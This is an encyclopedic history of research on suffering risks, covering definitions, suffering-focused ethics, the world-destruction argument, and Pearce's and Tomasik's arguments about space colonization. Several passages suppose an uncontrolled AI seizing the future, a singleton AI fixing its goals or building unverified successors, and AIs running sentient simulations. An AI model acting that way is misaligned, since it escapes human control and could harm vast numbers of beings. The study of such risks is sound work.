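# The history and early literature of research on suffering risks (s-risks)

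## What suffering risks are, and the ideas this history rests on

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. Researchers consider futures in which, for example, a civilization settles other star systems and runs them on the labour of miserable digital minds, a sadist gains permanent control of powerful technology, or wild animals starve and fall ill on many planets instead of one. As far as anyone knows, nothing of the kind has happened. The study of s-risks is partly moral philosophy and partly guesswork about future technology. Much of it has grown up within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most.

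Later writers usually start from the definition in David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). It defines s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus and Gloor measure "significant" against the suffering that the future holds in expectation, which is the total across all possible futures, with the suffering in each weighted by its probability. They count only "action-relevant" suffering, which Anthony DiGiovanni explains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

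The definition of s-risks leaves out suffering that nobody from Earth can affect, because there could be a lot of it. The universe is expanding, as Tobias Baumann (2018) notes in *A typology of s-risks*, so distant regions keep receding and some will stay out of reach whatever anyone builds. If those regions contained vast amounts of suffering, even the worst thing humanity's descendants could do across their own galaxy would be negligible by comparison, and nothing would count as an s-risk.

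Some writers instead define s-risks by comparison with past or present suffering. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, write that an s-risk would bring severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Baumann likewise requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, so he does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come true, although DiGiovanni's figures show the meat industry killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

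The two definitions can give different results. A civilization of 10^35 contented people might well exceed all the suffering in Earth's history through toothache alone, yet nobody who already expected such a civilization would find the toothache significant. The careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours runs into this problem in its profile of the field, *S-risks*. Its staff think it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, but they guess that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. A probability for "s-risks" therefore means little unless its author says which definition it uses.

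### Existential risks, extinction risks and s-risks

Existential risk is the older and better-known idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Althaus and Gloor quote, defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An extinction risk is an existential risk in which humanity dies out. It would also be an existential catastrophe if people survived but never came near what they might have achieved, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

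Many people write "existential risk" when they mean extinction, which Althaus and Gloor complain about. They also dislike the definition itself, because it puts a dead universe and a universe full of torment in the same category. Specialists also disagree about what the concept covers. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and discusses, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

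Althaus and Gloor use an example to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. In it, an event creates 10^25 unhappy individuals in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy individuals would outnumber the present human population about a million billion times over, and Althaus and Gloor class the event as an s-risk. But there would still be ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. Intelligent life would neither have died out nor lost its potential, so the event is not an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor add that some potential is wasted in a rather weak sense, since the unhappy individuals could have been happy too.

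The example works only if the expected amount of suffering is low. Their definition compares the new suffering with the suffering one expected anyway, and they give no figure for the expected suffering. If the expected number of suffering beings were 10^30, then 10^25 more would raise it by a thousandth of one percent, and hardly anyone would call that significant.

Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives a case for each of the four possible combinations:

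| | S-risk | No s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Uncontrolled AI | Empty universe |
| No existential risk | Suffering subroutines | Utopian future |

Extinction alone would leave an empty universe, which would be an immense loss but would involve no suffering. A suffering subroutine is a part of a larger computation that might itself suffer, such as a learning process driven by punishment signals. A thriving civilization could rely on such subroutines everywhere, and so fulfil its potential, as most people understand the word, while causing an enormous amount of pain. Uncontrolled AI is both an existential risk and an s-risk if it takes control of the future from humans and also creates minds that suffer. If it also kills everyone, the same event is an extinction, an existential catastrophe and the realization of an s-risk.

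Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what counts as humanity's "potential". In a conference talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and as the worst of that class in scope (how many beings an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). He qualifies this in the published text with the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering may regard that universe as humanity's full potential, in which case an s-risk has occurred without an existential catastrophe. Someone else may think that a future with severe suffering has failed to reach its potential. Baumann allows that, on this view, every s-risk is existential by definition. Because the disagreement is about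 values, a more precise wording of Bostrom's definition would not settle it.

### The moral views behind the debate

Most arguments for working on s-risks begin with longtermism, the view that people today should focus on influencing the long-term future. DiGiovanni divides this view into a moral claim, that the large majority of beings who matter may not exist yet, and an empirical claim, that people alive now can predictably help them. The empirical claim is less certain, because events that nobody can foresee may cancel or reverse whatever good an action does, a problem philosophers call "cluelessness." One reply is to look for lasting conditions that could begin soon, such as an AI taking control and fixing its own goals in place. Making a bad condition of that kind less likely would only require predicting the near term. This helps, but it is still hard to tell which lasting conditions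 lead to s-risks.

Longtermists disagree about what a good future is. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that all utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, value well-being, give everyone's well-being equal weight and add it up. Classical utilitarians also accept hedonism, on which well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and the "total view" of population ethics, on which an extra happy life makes the world better. Happiness and suffering are symmetrical on this account. In Sotala and Gloor's illustration, 10^20 people living happily may be as good as 10^20 people living in misery is bad.

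People with suffering-focused ethics reject the symmetry. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Gloor describes the term as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. He says most of these views also allow for other values. People can be more or less suffering-focused. In DiGiovanni's example, an act would cause one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. Someone who refuses this trade is more suffering-focused than someone who accepts it.

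Negative utilitarianism is the starkest of these views. It holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and that no amount of happiness makes up for an increase in suffering. Many people hold a milder view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry. They think it is bad to create a miserable life and at best neutral to create a happy one. This is compatible with thinking it good to make existing people happier.

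A little arithmetic shows how much turns on these differences. Let r be the number of units of happiness that someone requires to make up for one unit of suffering; Althaus and Gloor call this the normative exchange rate. If the future holds H units of happiness and S of suffering in expectation, then its value to that person is H − rS, which is positive only when H/S is greater than r. Now take two people who both expect a hundred units of happiness for every unit of suffering. For the one whose r is 1, each such bundle is worth 100 − 1 = 99. For the one whose r is 1,000 it is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900. They agree on every fact about the future, and one of them has a strong reason to make sure that it happens while the other has none. (All this supposes that happiness and suffering have common units, which is itself open to dispute.)

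Even so, people don't need a large r to care about s-risks. Even classical utilitarians, who seem the least likely to care, have reason to. Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian might accept a future in which a fraction of the population suffers horribly, or in which the miserable outnumber the happy for a while, if greater happiness elsewhere or later required it. But she would want to avoid under all circumstances a future in which predominantly unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of time. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, has a more direct reason to worry, as does anyone who believes that people or animals have a right not to suffer needlessly.

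Uncertainty about ethics is another reason to work on s-risks. People disagree much less about whether agony is bad than about what makes a life or a world good. DiGiovanni argues that someone unsure which moral view is right might therefore favour work on s-risks, even if it is not the top priority under the view they find most likely. People have also used this uncertainty to argue for preventing extinction first, because survivors can keep thinking about ethics and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that survival alone is not enough to keep this possible. If people spread to distant stars before they have done that thinking, they may be too far apart to act together on what they conclude.

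These arguments make it plausible that almost everyone has some reason to want s-risks reduced. But as Daniel acknowledges, they do not show that everyone should put s-risks first, because the worst imaginable outcome can still be too improbable, or too hard to prevent, to deserve the most effort. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

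### How an s-risk could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk arises when someone pursues a goal by an efficient method that happens to cause a great deal of suffering, and either does not care or is unwilling to use a less efficient method to avoid it. His examples include an advanced AI that runs huge numbers of simulations to learn about human psychology. If the simulations were sentient, meaning detailed enough that the beings inside them could feel, the AI might cause vast suffering without having any interest in causing it.

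In an agential s-risk, someone intends to cause harm. The clearest example is a sadistic ruler with future technology, but the harm does not have to come from sadism. Baumann also includes warring parties who threaten the worst outcomes they can devise to make the other side yield.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, hunger, disease and predation might be common among animals on many planets, as they are on Earth. If humans had brought the animals there while making the planets habitable, Baumann would class the suffering as an incidental s-risk instead. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying kind, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He acknowledges that all his examples are informed guesses, and that together they might make up only a small fraction of all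 s-risks.

Two terms from AI research recur throughout this literature. A superintelligence is a mind, usually an artificial one, that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. DiGiovanni thinks alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. An aligned AI would obey a cruel owner, or an owner who gives no thought to digital minds. And it may be possible to steer an AI away from the behaviour that causes mass suffering without fully solving alignment.

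### People and organizations

- Nick Bostrom, philosopher, who defined existential risk and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- Brian Tomasik, essayist, who has written about reducing suffering since 2006.
- David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, authors of the 2016 definition of s-risk.
- Kaj Sotala, co-author with Gloor of the 2017 paper on superintelligence and suffering.
- Max Daniel, who gave the 2017 conference talk on s-risks.
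- Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, co-founders of the Center for Reducing Suffering, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*.
- Anthony DiGiovanni, author of the Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory guide.
- The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), founded in 2013 and later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group focused on s-risks.
- The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a research group that works on suffering-focused ethics and on practical ways to reduce s-risks.
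- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group whose research overlaps with work on s-risks.

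## Before the subject had a name, to 2010

The values of the people who began to study s-risks go back to an argument among moral philosophers in the 1940s and 1950s about whether suffering matters more than happiness. Much of their picture of the future came from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to carry humans beyond their biological limits, and who were arguing on the internet about artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines by the late 1990s. Brian Tomasik, who started writing as a student in 2006, drew on both groups.

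### Popper and the world-exploder

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave relieving suffering priority over promoting happiness in his mostly political book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a web page that collects the main passages, quotes him as seeing "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He thought that someone in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. Popper wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave the pursuit of happiness mostly to private initiative, because a ruler who promises the greatest happiness has a ready excuse for dictatorship.

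In a longer version of the passage, quoted on the site Quotewise, Popper also criticized utilitarians for subtracting pain from pleasure, which requires putting both on one continuous scale and treating pain as negative pleasure. He thought this was a moral mistake, above all when one person feels the pain and another feels the pleasure.

The best-known reply is R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would prevent the suffering, however slight, that everyone now alive is certain to experience before dying of natural causes, so a negative utilitarian has to call it the ruler's duty. Nearly everyone else would call it wicked, and Smart concluded that the principle leads to absurd and even wicked judgments.

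Smart made the same point about single killings. He argued that the years of toothache and illness ahead of a man will usually outweigh the brief pain of a knife in the back. The man's family would grieve, and a society without a rule against murder might fall into chaos, but the state could prevent the chaos by licensing killings.

Smart admitted that his example did not quite work against Popper himself, who had two other principles besides the one about suffering: tolerate the tolerant, and no tyranny. A man who blows up the world is presumably a tyrant. Smart answered first that tyranny is wrong mainly because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead. Second, he thought that even if the other principles stood on their own, anyone who took the principle about suffering seriously would let it override them. This second answer is weak, because someone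 with three basic principles can take each of them seriously without always giving the same one priority. Smart's argument works much better against a person who holds that minimizing suffering is the whole of morality.

According to Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already published a version of the argument in 1955, as an objection to his own theory. Many philosophers have endorsed the argument since, including J. J. C. Smart and, in 2013, Toby Ord.

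Some of the replies are practical. H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins pointed out in 1963 that beings who suffer could evolve on Earth again after everyone had died. (Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.) Knutsson adds that if only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, whose lives may be worse than ours, and nobody left to help them. Aliens might also settle the regions of space that humans would have settled, and treat the inhabitants worse. On the other hand, extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering to other planets. Knutsson does not claim to know how these considerations balance out, but weighing them already involves the kind of question that s-risk researchers ask, which is how much suffering there would be in the universe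 with us and without us.

A practical reply does not defend the principle itself, though, because Smart can stipulate that nothing will evolve again and that there are no aliens. Knutsson's main argument avoids this difficulty. He argues that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally and which critics of negative utilitarianism usually prefer, has the same problem. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that a traditional utilitarian cannot object to someone who painlessly kills everybody and replaces them with equally happy people. If the replacements would be slightly happier in total, traditional utilitarianism makes it a duty to kill and replace everybody.

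In some cases, only the traditional utilitarian has to kill. For example, the present population might have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering if it lives on, while a larger population of replacements would have 200 and 50. Traditional utilitarianism requires the killing because net happiness would rise from 90 to 150, but negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would rise from 10 to 50. Knutsson also finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to excuse than killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal. He concludes that Smart's argument gives no reason to abandon negative utilitarianism for traditional utilitarianism. This seems right as a comparison of the two theories, but someone who thinks that killing everyone is wrong whatever the totals are could still take it as a reason to reject both.

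A person can give suffering priority and still limit what anyone may do to reduce it. BLTC Research's *Apocalypse Now?*, an undated reply on one of David Pearce's websites, defends this position by analogy with pain research. Killing patients with chronic pain might be the easiest way to abolish it, but nobody thinks less of pain research for that reason, because everybody assumes that researchers may not kill people. Others have changed the theory of value instead. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces the minimizing of suffering with a theory based on needs, to avoid the conclusion that morality requires an end to all sentient life.

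### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

David Pearce, a philosopher who had studied at Oxford, promised the kind of paradise on earth that Popper distrusted, and described it in some biochemical detail. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would remove suffering from all sentient life "over the next thousand years or so". He expected the world's last unpleasant experience to be a precisely datable event. Part of his ethical case for the project was negative utilitarian.

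Pearce begins with the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people's moods to drift back towards their usual level after good or bad luck. Lottery winners and newlyweds, for example, soon feel much as they did before. He blames feedback mechanisms in the brain, which evolved because anxious and discontented animals left more offspring. Political reform cannot change these mechanisms and recreational drugs only trigger them, so he wants to alter the genes behind them. In the meantime, he hopes for better mood-lifting drugs. He cites tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s who became unexpectedly cheerful on iproniazid and did not need increasing doses to stay that way.

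Pearce argues that people who never feel bad could still be motivated, because motivation requires only differences in feeling. A person whose moods ranged from very good to sublime would still have a reason to prefer one thing to another. He calls this a motivational system based on "gradients of bliss". It is his reply to the obvious worry that such people would never do anything, like a laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and ignores its food.

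Pearce gave later writers the idea that ending suffering, in animals as well as humans, could be a long-term technological project. His writing conveyed little sense of danger. In his manifesto, he described the abolition of suffering as our destiny as well as our duty. One critic worried that humanity might get permanently stuck in a state better than today's but far from the best. Pearce replied, on HedWeb's *Objections* pages, that the worry was serious, but that even a severely sub-optimal result would be far preferable to the present.

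Pearce eventually extended the project to other planets. In HedWeb's reply to another objection, he considers whether our descendants should send self-reproducing robots across the galaxy to rescue animals that suffer there. He concedes that the idea sounds crazy, and that crossing a galaxy of 400 billion stars might take millions or tens of millions of years. But if such animals exist and cannot help themselves, he sees no reason why distance should remove the duty to help them. Pearce wrote the replies after 1995, and this one mentions the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers announced only in 1998, so at least that passage is no earlier than 1998. The reply shows that someone in these circles had thought about suffering on an astronomical scale, though as a problem for space travellers to solve. Tomasik later asked whether space travellers would increase suffering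 instead.

### Bad futures among the transhumanists

Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, according to the EA Forum's entry on Pearce. People also met on the mailing list of the Extropians, transhumanists with an especially strong faith in progress. Almost twenty years later, one participant recalled in a comment on Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* that s-risks had been among the things people on the list were "pointing at" before anyone spoke of existential risk.

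That claim comes from one person, who called his own memory "somewhat fuzzy", and the details he gave support only part of it. He remembered worries about rogue nanotechnology ("grey goo"), AI, aliens, pandemics and nuclear weapons, most of them about everybody dying. Some discussion was about futures in which people would survive but not want to live. He was sure that s-risks were part of this, but thought the real concern was that future people's values would drift away from ours. He also remembered that the participants were mostly optimists and had nothing like the later habit of looking for risks to avoid.

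Bostrom turned such worries into an academic subject. SJ Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the first wave of research on existential risk, in the 2000s, as the product of an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. The 2002 paper in which Bostrom defined existential risk also sorted such risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

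| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction |
| Crunches | Human life goes on, but humanity can never develop into something posthuman |
| Shrieks | A posthuman civilization arises, but realizes only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilization arises and gradually loses almost everything of value |

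In all but the first class, somebody survives. A shriek could be a world under a badly designed superintelligence or a permanent totalitarian government, and either might be a terrible place to live. Bostrom's scheme therefore covered most of the terrible futures that later writers discuss. But he defined every class by what humanity fails to achieve. A posthuman civilization whose members were mediocre but content and one whose members were tortured would both be shrieks, and the scheme did not rank the second as worse.

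Bostrom's rule for action has the same gap. He recommended maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. This would include the future that Althaus and Gloor later imagined, with 10^25 unhappy individuals among 10^35 happy ones.

A year later Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", which did more than any other early paper to make the size of the future part of the argument. He worked with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to have about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilization might draw enough power from each star for 10^42 computer operations per second, and a human brain might need 10^17. Then

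10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38,

so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10^38 lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years in return for cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

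Bostrom assumed that these lives would be worth living. The same calculation works without that assumption and can be used to count miserable lives. If one life in a billion were wretched, there would be 10^29 wretched lives every century, more than ten billion billion for each person alive today. Someone who could halve that proportion would spare far more people than have ever lived.

Whether it is better to reduce the proportion of wretched lives or to work on survival depends on how many happy lives it takes to offset one wretched life. If one life in a billion were wretched, a figure invented for illustration, halving that proportion would mean 5 × 10^28 fewer wretched lives per century. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add about 10^36 happy lives per century in expectation. If one happy life offset one wretched life, the improvement in survival would be worth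 twenty million times as much. If it took more than a billion, the suffering would outweigh the happiness, and each century of delay in colonizing space would be welcome. If one life in ten were wretched, delay would be welcome at any ratio above nine. Bostrom's paper thus made it urgent to know how much suffering a large future would contain, but it offered no estimate.

### Tomasik and the wild animals

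Tomasik was broadly a utilitarian by the time he left high school in Guilderland, New York, in 2005. That year, Peter Singer's essays persuaded him to take animal suffering seriously. Other reading led him to suspect that insects might feel pain and to wonder whether wild animals are more often happy than miserable. In 2006 he exchanged letters with Pearce and then made a website for the philosophical writings he had been collecting. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates the domain's registration to 12 June 2006 and the first essays to the same month. The collection was about utilitarianism until 2008, when Tomasik renamed it *Essays on Reducing Suffering*.

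Tomasik signed his early work "Alan Dawrst", so readers who search for his own name will miss some texts from this period. He graduated from Swarthmore College in 2009 with a degree in computer science, then worked on search ranking at Microsoft, where he gave away a large part of his salary.

"The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" appeared on the site in July 2009. Tomasik first argues that wild animals far outnumber the animals on farms and in laboratories, and that they endure hunger, cold, disease, parasites and the constant fear of predators. People who worry about animals mostly focus on what humans do to them, which on this view is a small part of all animal suffering.

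His second argument concerns early death. It matters more than the first, because large numbers of wild animals would be good if most of them were happy. Many species produce huge numbers of young, few of which live to breed. If a pair of fish lays a thousand eggs and all of them hatch, then in a stable population an average of two offspring live to replace their parents. The other 998 starve or get eaten, often within days. If each of those deaths involves some suffering, each survivor would need enough happiness in its life to outweigh the suffering of 499 deaths.

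The weakest point is whether a newly hatched fish can suffer at all, a doubt Tomasik takes up himself. Even if hatchlings have only a one percent chance of being sentient, each survivor would still have to enjoy about five times as much happiness as one early death involves suffering for expected happiness to match expected suffering. But the calculation also depends on how bad a quick death is compared with a whole adult life, which nobody knows how to measure. The argument gives good reason to doubt that nature contains more happiness than suffering, but it does not prove that suffering predominates.

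Tomasik was cautious about what to do. Ecosystems are complicated, and large interventions might easily make things worse, so he asked for research on sentience and welfare, and for more people to care about the subject. He has also considered destroying habitats, because animals who never exist cannot suffer. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen objects that our duty not to kill or displace animals is stricter than our duty to prevent their suffering, and he would allow only careful measures that improve their lives. BLTC Research gave a similar reply on Pearce's behalf.

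The essay's discussion of the future matters most to the history of s-risks. Humans might make other planets habitable, send microbes to distant worlds, or run computer simulations detailed enough to contain minds. Each could reproduce the misery of nature on a much larger scale. Tomasik wanted animal advocates to win sympathy for wild animals before anyone could do these things. Pearce had imagined humans relieving suffering on other planets, whereas Tomasik warned that they might spread it there.

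The first version of the essay dates from 2009. A revised version appeared in the journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* in November 2015, so scholars cite the essay as "Tomasik 2015", a label they also use for other texts. The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website includes revisions up to 2020, so readers who want to know what Tomasik thought in 2009 need an archived copy of the original page.

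Tomasik also joined discussions on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Its members already agreed that well-being is what matters, so they could go straight to questions that would have seemed bizarre almost anywhere else, such as whether insects count or whether the survival of humanity is a good thing. But the debate took place in forum posts, and newcomers had no paper or textbook that summarized it.

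By 2010, most of the ideas behind s-risk research had appeared, but in scattered places. Nobody had defined a class of risks by the amount of suffering they involve. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had been studying existential risks at Oxford since 2005, but no organization focused mainly on suffering in the far future, and the Foundational Research Institute was not founded until 2013. Pearce had a plan for rewriting the genomes of living things, and Tomasik had called for research and wider sympathy. Neither had worked out how to keep a civilization with advanced AI and interstellar travel from creating suffering on a vast scale, or whether it would be better if no such civilization came about.

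## The first sustained argument: space colonization and suffering, 2011 to 2013

In December 2011, Tomasik wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay on whether people who care above all about suffering should want humanity to spread into space. He concluded that space colonization, the large-scale settlement of other planets and star systems by humans, their descendants or machines, would probably increase suffering, but that people who agree with him should not try to stop it. He revised the essay heavily in 2012 and 2013 and last changed it in July 2019. Scholars often cite it as Tomasik (2015), after a version dated 9 April of that year.

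### Who would control the future

Tomasik thinks it is far from certain that someone with recognizably human values will be in charge of a future in space, though people who look forward to such a future usually assume so. He starts with a scenario of Bostrom's, in which beings who spend time on fun, leisure and friendship lose out to beings who devote everything to competing. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a single agent or governing structure strong enough to control evolution, could prevent this. But a singleton might not have human values either. It could be an AI with a goal that humans find pointless, its designers might care mainly about their own gain, or its goals might change as it modified itself. Tomasik also mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton afraid of alien competitors might hurry to build more powerful successors before it could check that they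 shared its goals.

Human values will prevail only if a singleton arises, is more than a blind optimizer, keeps its values stable, and has designers who care about human values. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met given the ones before it (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of meeting all four would be about 24 percent.

Tomasik disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and then do the right thing whatever its designers wanted. He doubts that there is a moral truth to discover, and even if there is one, he sees no reason why a superintelligence would care about it. Many brilliant people, for example, know what happens to farm animals and eat meat anyway.

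Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. His argument appears in an appendix to Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 2018 article *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Christiano thinks that long competition favours patience over selfishness. An altruist who wants to shape the distant future has the same reasons as an egoist to survive and gather resources now, so competition need not eliminate altruists. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Tomasik accepts the logic but doubts the conclusion. He thinks humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

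### Four sources of suffering

Tomasik expects colonization to multiply suffering even if humans stay in control. People might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate sentient beings, build computers that rely on subroutines that suffer, or do something terrible that nobody has thought of yet.

His worry about wild animals continues the argument of his 2009 essay, and he returned to it in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering* (2014). But by 2011 he thought biological animals might not be the main problem. Making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years at least, whereas he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Digital minds also don't need habitable planets. In the long run he was more worried about people who want to seed lifeless planets throughout the galaxy, which some of them consider a moral duty.

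Pearce had hoped that humans would rescue suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but points out that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. His best argument is that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, while a spacefaring civilization could use much more of it to run computations. Earth, for example, intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a civilization captured all the Sun's light, and its computations contained only a billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth does, they would still contain more suffering in total. Tomasik therefore thinks colonization would increase total suffering even if every planet within reach had miserable animals on it and humans rescued them all.

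Some of these computations might be sentient simulations. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to estimate what sorts of aliens exist, or simulate animals that could have evolved but never did. Most of the simulated animals would die painfully soon after birth, as most animals do in nature. AIs at war might plan by simulating battles, and accurate simulations might require modeling the combatants in detail. Suffering subroutines could be even more common, because they would be part of ordinary computing. If the most efficient learning programs turned out to resemble the systems that produce pain in our brains, Tomasik expects that people would often care more about profit and power than about pity.

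Tomasik thinks that the largest source of future suffering may well be a complete surprise, such as a discovery in physics or neuroscience. Most discoveries that would let people greatly reduce suffering would also let them greatly increase it. If someone found an enormous new supply of computing power, most people would want to use it to create more minds. But he describes one kind of discovery that might mainly reduce suffering. He sees perhaps a 10 percent chance that, on reflection, he would come to think suffering is common in simple physical processes throughout the universe. If it is, our descendants might learn to alter those processes without giving up much else they value.

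Tomasik doubts that an uncontrolled AI with a trivial goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would avoid causing suffering. An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would have reason to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures. It would also need large numbers of intelligent machines to run its mines and factories, and those machines might be sentient too.

### The 70 percent estimate, and Omelas

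Tomasik gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonization by humans or posthumans would cause more suffering than it reduces. Reducing Suffering's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, a table of his views, gives 72 percent. Both numbers are Tomasik's overall judgment after considering arguments such as those above, not the output of a model.

The 70 percent estimate is easy to misread because it leaves out happiness. When Tomasik asked other people whether colonization would cause "net suffering", one classical utilitarian took this to mean more suffering than happiness and put the chance at 1 percent. The same person put the chance that suffering itself would increase at 99 percent, but later disowned both figures. Tomasik then reworded the question. He added that, if one measured happiness and suffering as a typical classical utilitarian would, he might put the chance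 of more suffering than happiness slightly below 50 percent. A classical utilitarian could therefore accept the 70 percent estimate and still want to colonize space.

Tomasik argued against that choice in *Omelas and Space Colonization* (2013). In a short story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the people of the city of Omelas live in paradise only as long as one child stays locked in a dark room, starving. Tomasik thinks that anyone who finds this arrangement repugnant should also reconsider colonizing space, because almost any realistic future would contain a much higher proportion of suffering than Omelas. He thinks even people who approve of Omelas should hesitate, since colonization might produce more suffering than happiness.

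One objection is that the child's misery is certain, whereas suffering in space is only a risk. A future civilization might, in theory, abolish it completely. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but cannot have their paradise otherwise. This shows that good intentions don't separate the two cases, but it doesn't address the difference between certain and possible harm. People impose small risks of terrible harm on others whenever they drive a car. A better reply is that in a civilization of 10^35 people, a small risk to each person makes it practically certain that a great many will suffer. If one person in a billion billion lived as the child does, there would be 10^17 of them.

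The comparison still cannot persuade someone who thinks that enough happiness makes up for the child's suffering. Tomasik thought so himself when he first read the story in 2006. By 2013 he believed that happiness has no value of its own, and since 2022 he has given it a tiny amount of value.

### If aliens would come anyway

Keeping humans at home might achieve little if aliens would settle the same region of space later. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilization, since they seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, though he adds that people naturally prefer the morals they grew up with. To compare the outcomes, he assigns −0.5 to colonization under human values, −1 to colonization by aliens, and 0 to an empty region of space. Let P be the probability that aliens will come if humans do not, so that staying home has an expected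 value of −P. If human values were certain to stay in control, it would be better for humans to go whenever P is above 0.5.

But human values might lose control. Let Q be the probability that ruthless competition or an uncontrolled AI takes over colonization from Earth, with a result as bad as the alien one. The value of colonization from Earth is then

−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q).

For Q = 0.5 this comes to −0.75, so it is better for humans to go only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 0.5 is too low, because the dominant power on Earth has changed many times. The general threshold for P is (1 + Q)/2, so if Q were 0.8, P would have to exceed 0.9. He finds it hard to be more than 75 percent confident that aliens would come, because nobody has seen any sign of them, though he knows of an argument that the probability is quite high.

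Aliens might lose control of their machines too. In a second version of the calculation, Tomasik assumes that they are as likely to do so as humans are, and he lets H stand for the value of colonization by an uncontrolled AI, whoever built it. With Q = 0.5, it is better for humans to go if

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

If such an AI would cause no suffering, H is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. If H is −1, the threshold is again 0.75, and if H is −10, it is about 0.95. The worse an uncontrolled AI would be, the less the relative kindness of humans and aliens matters, so P has to be closer to 1 to justify going first.

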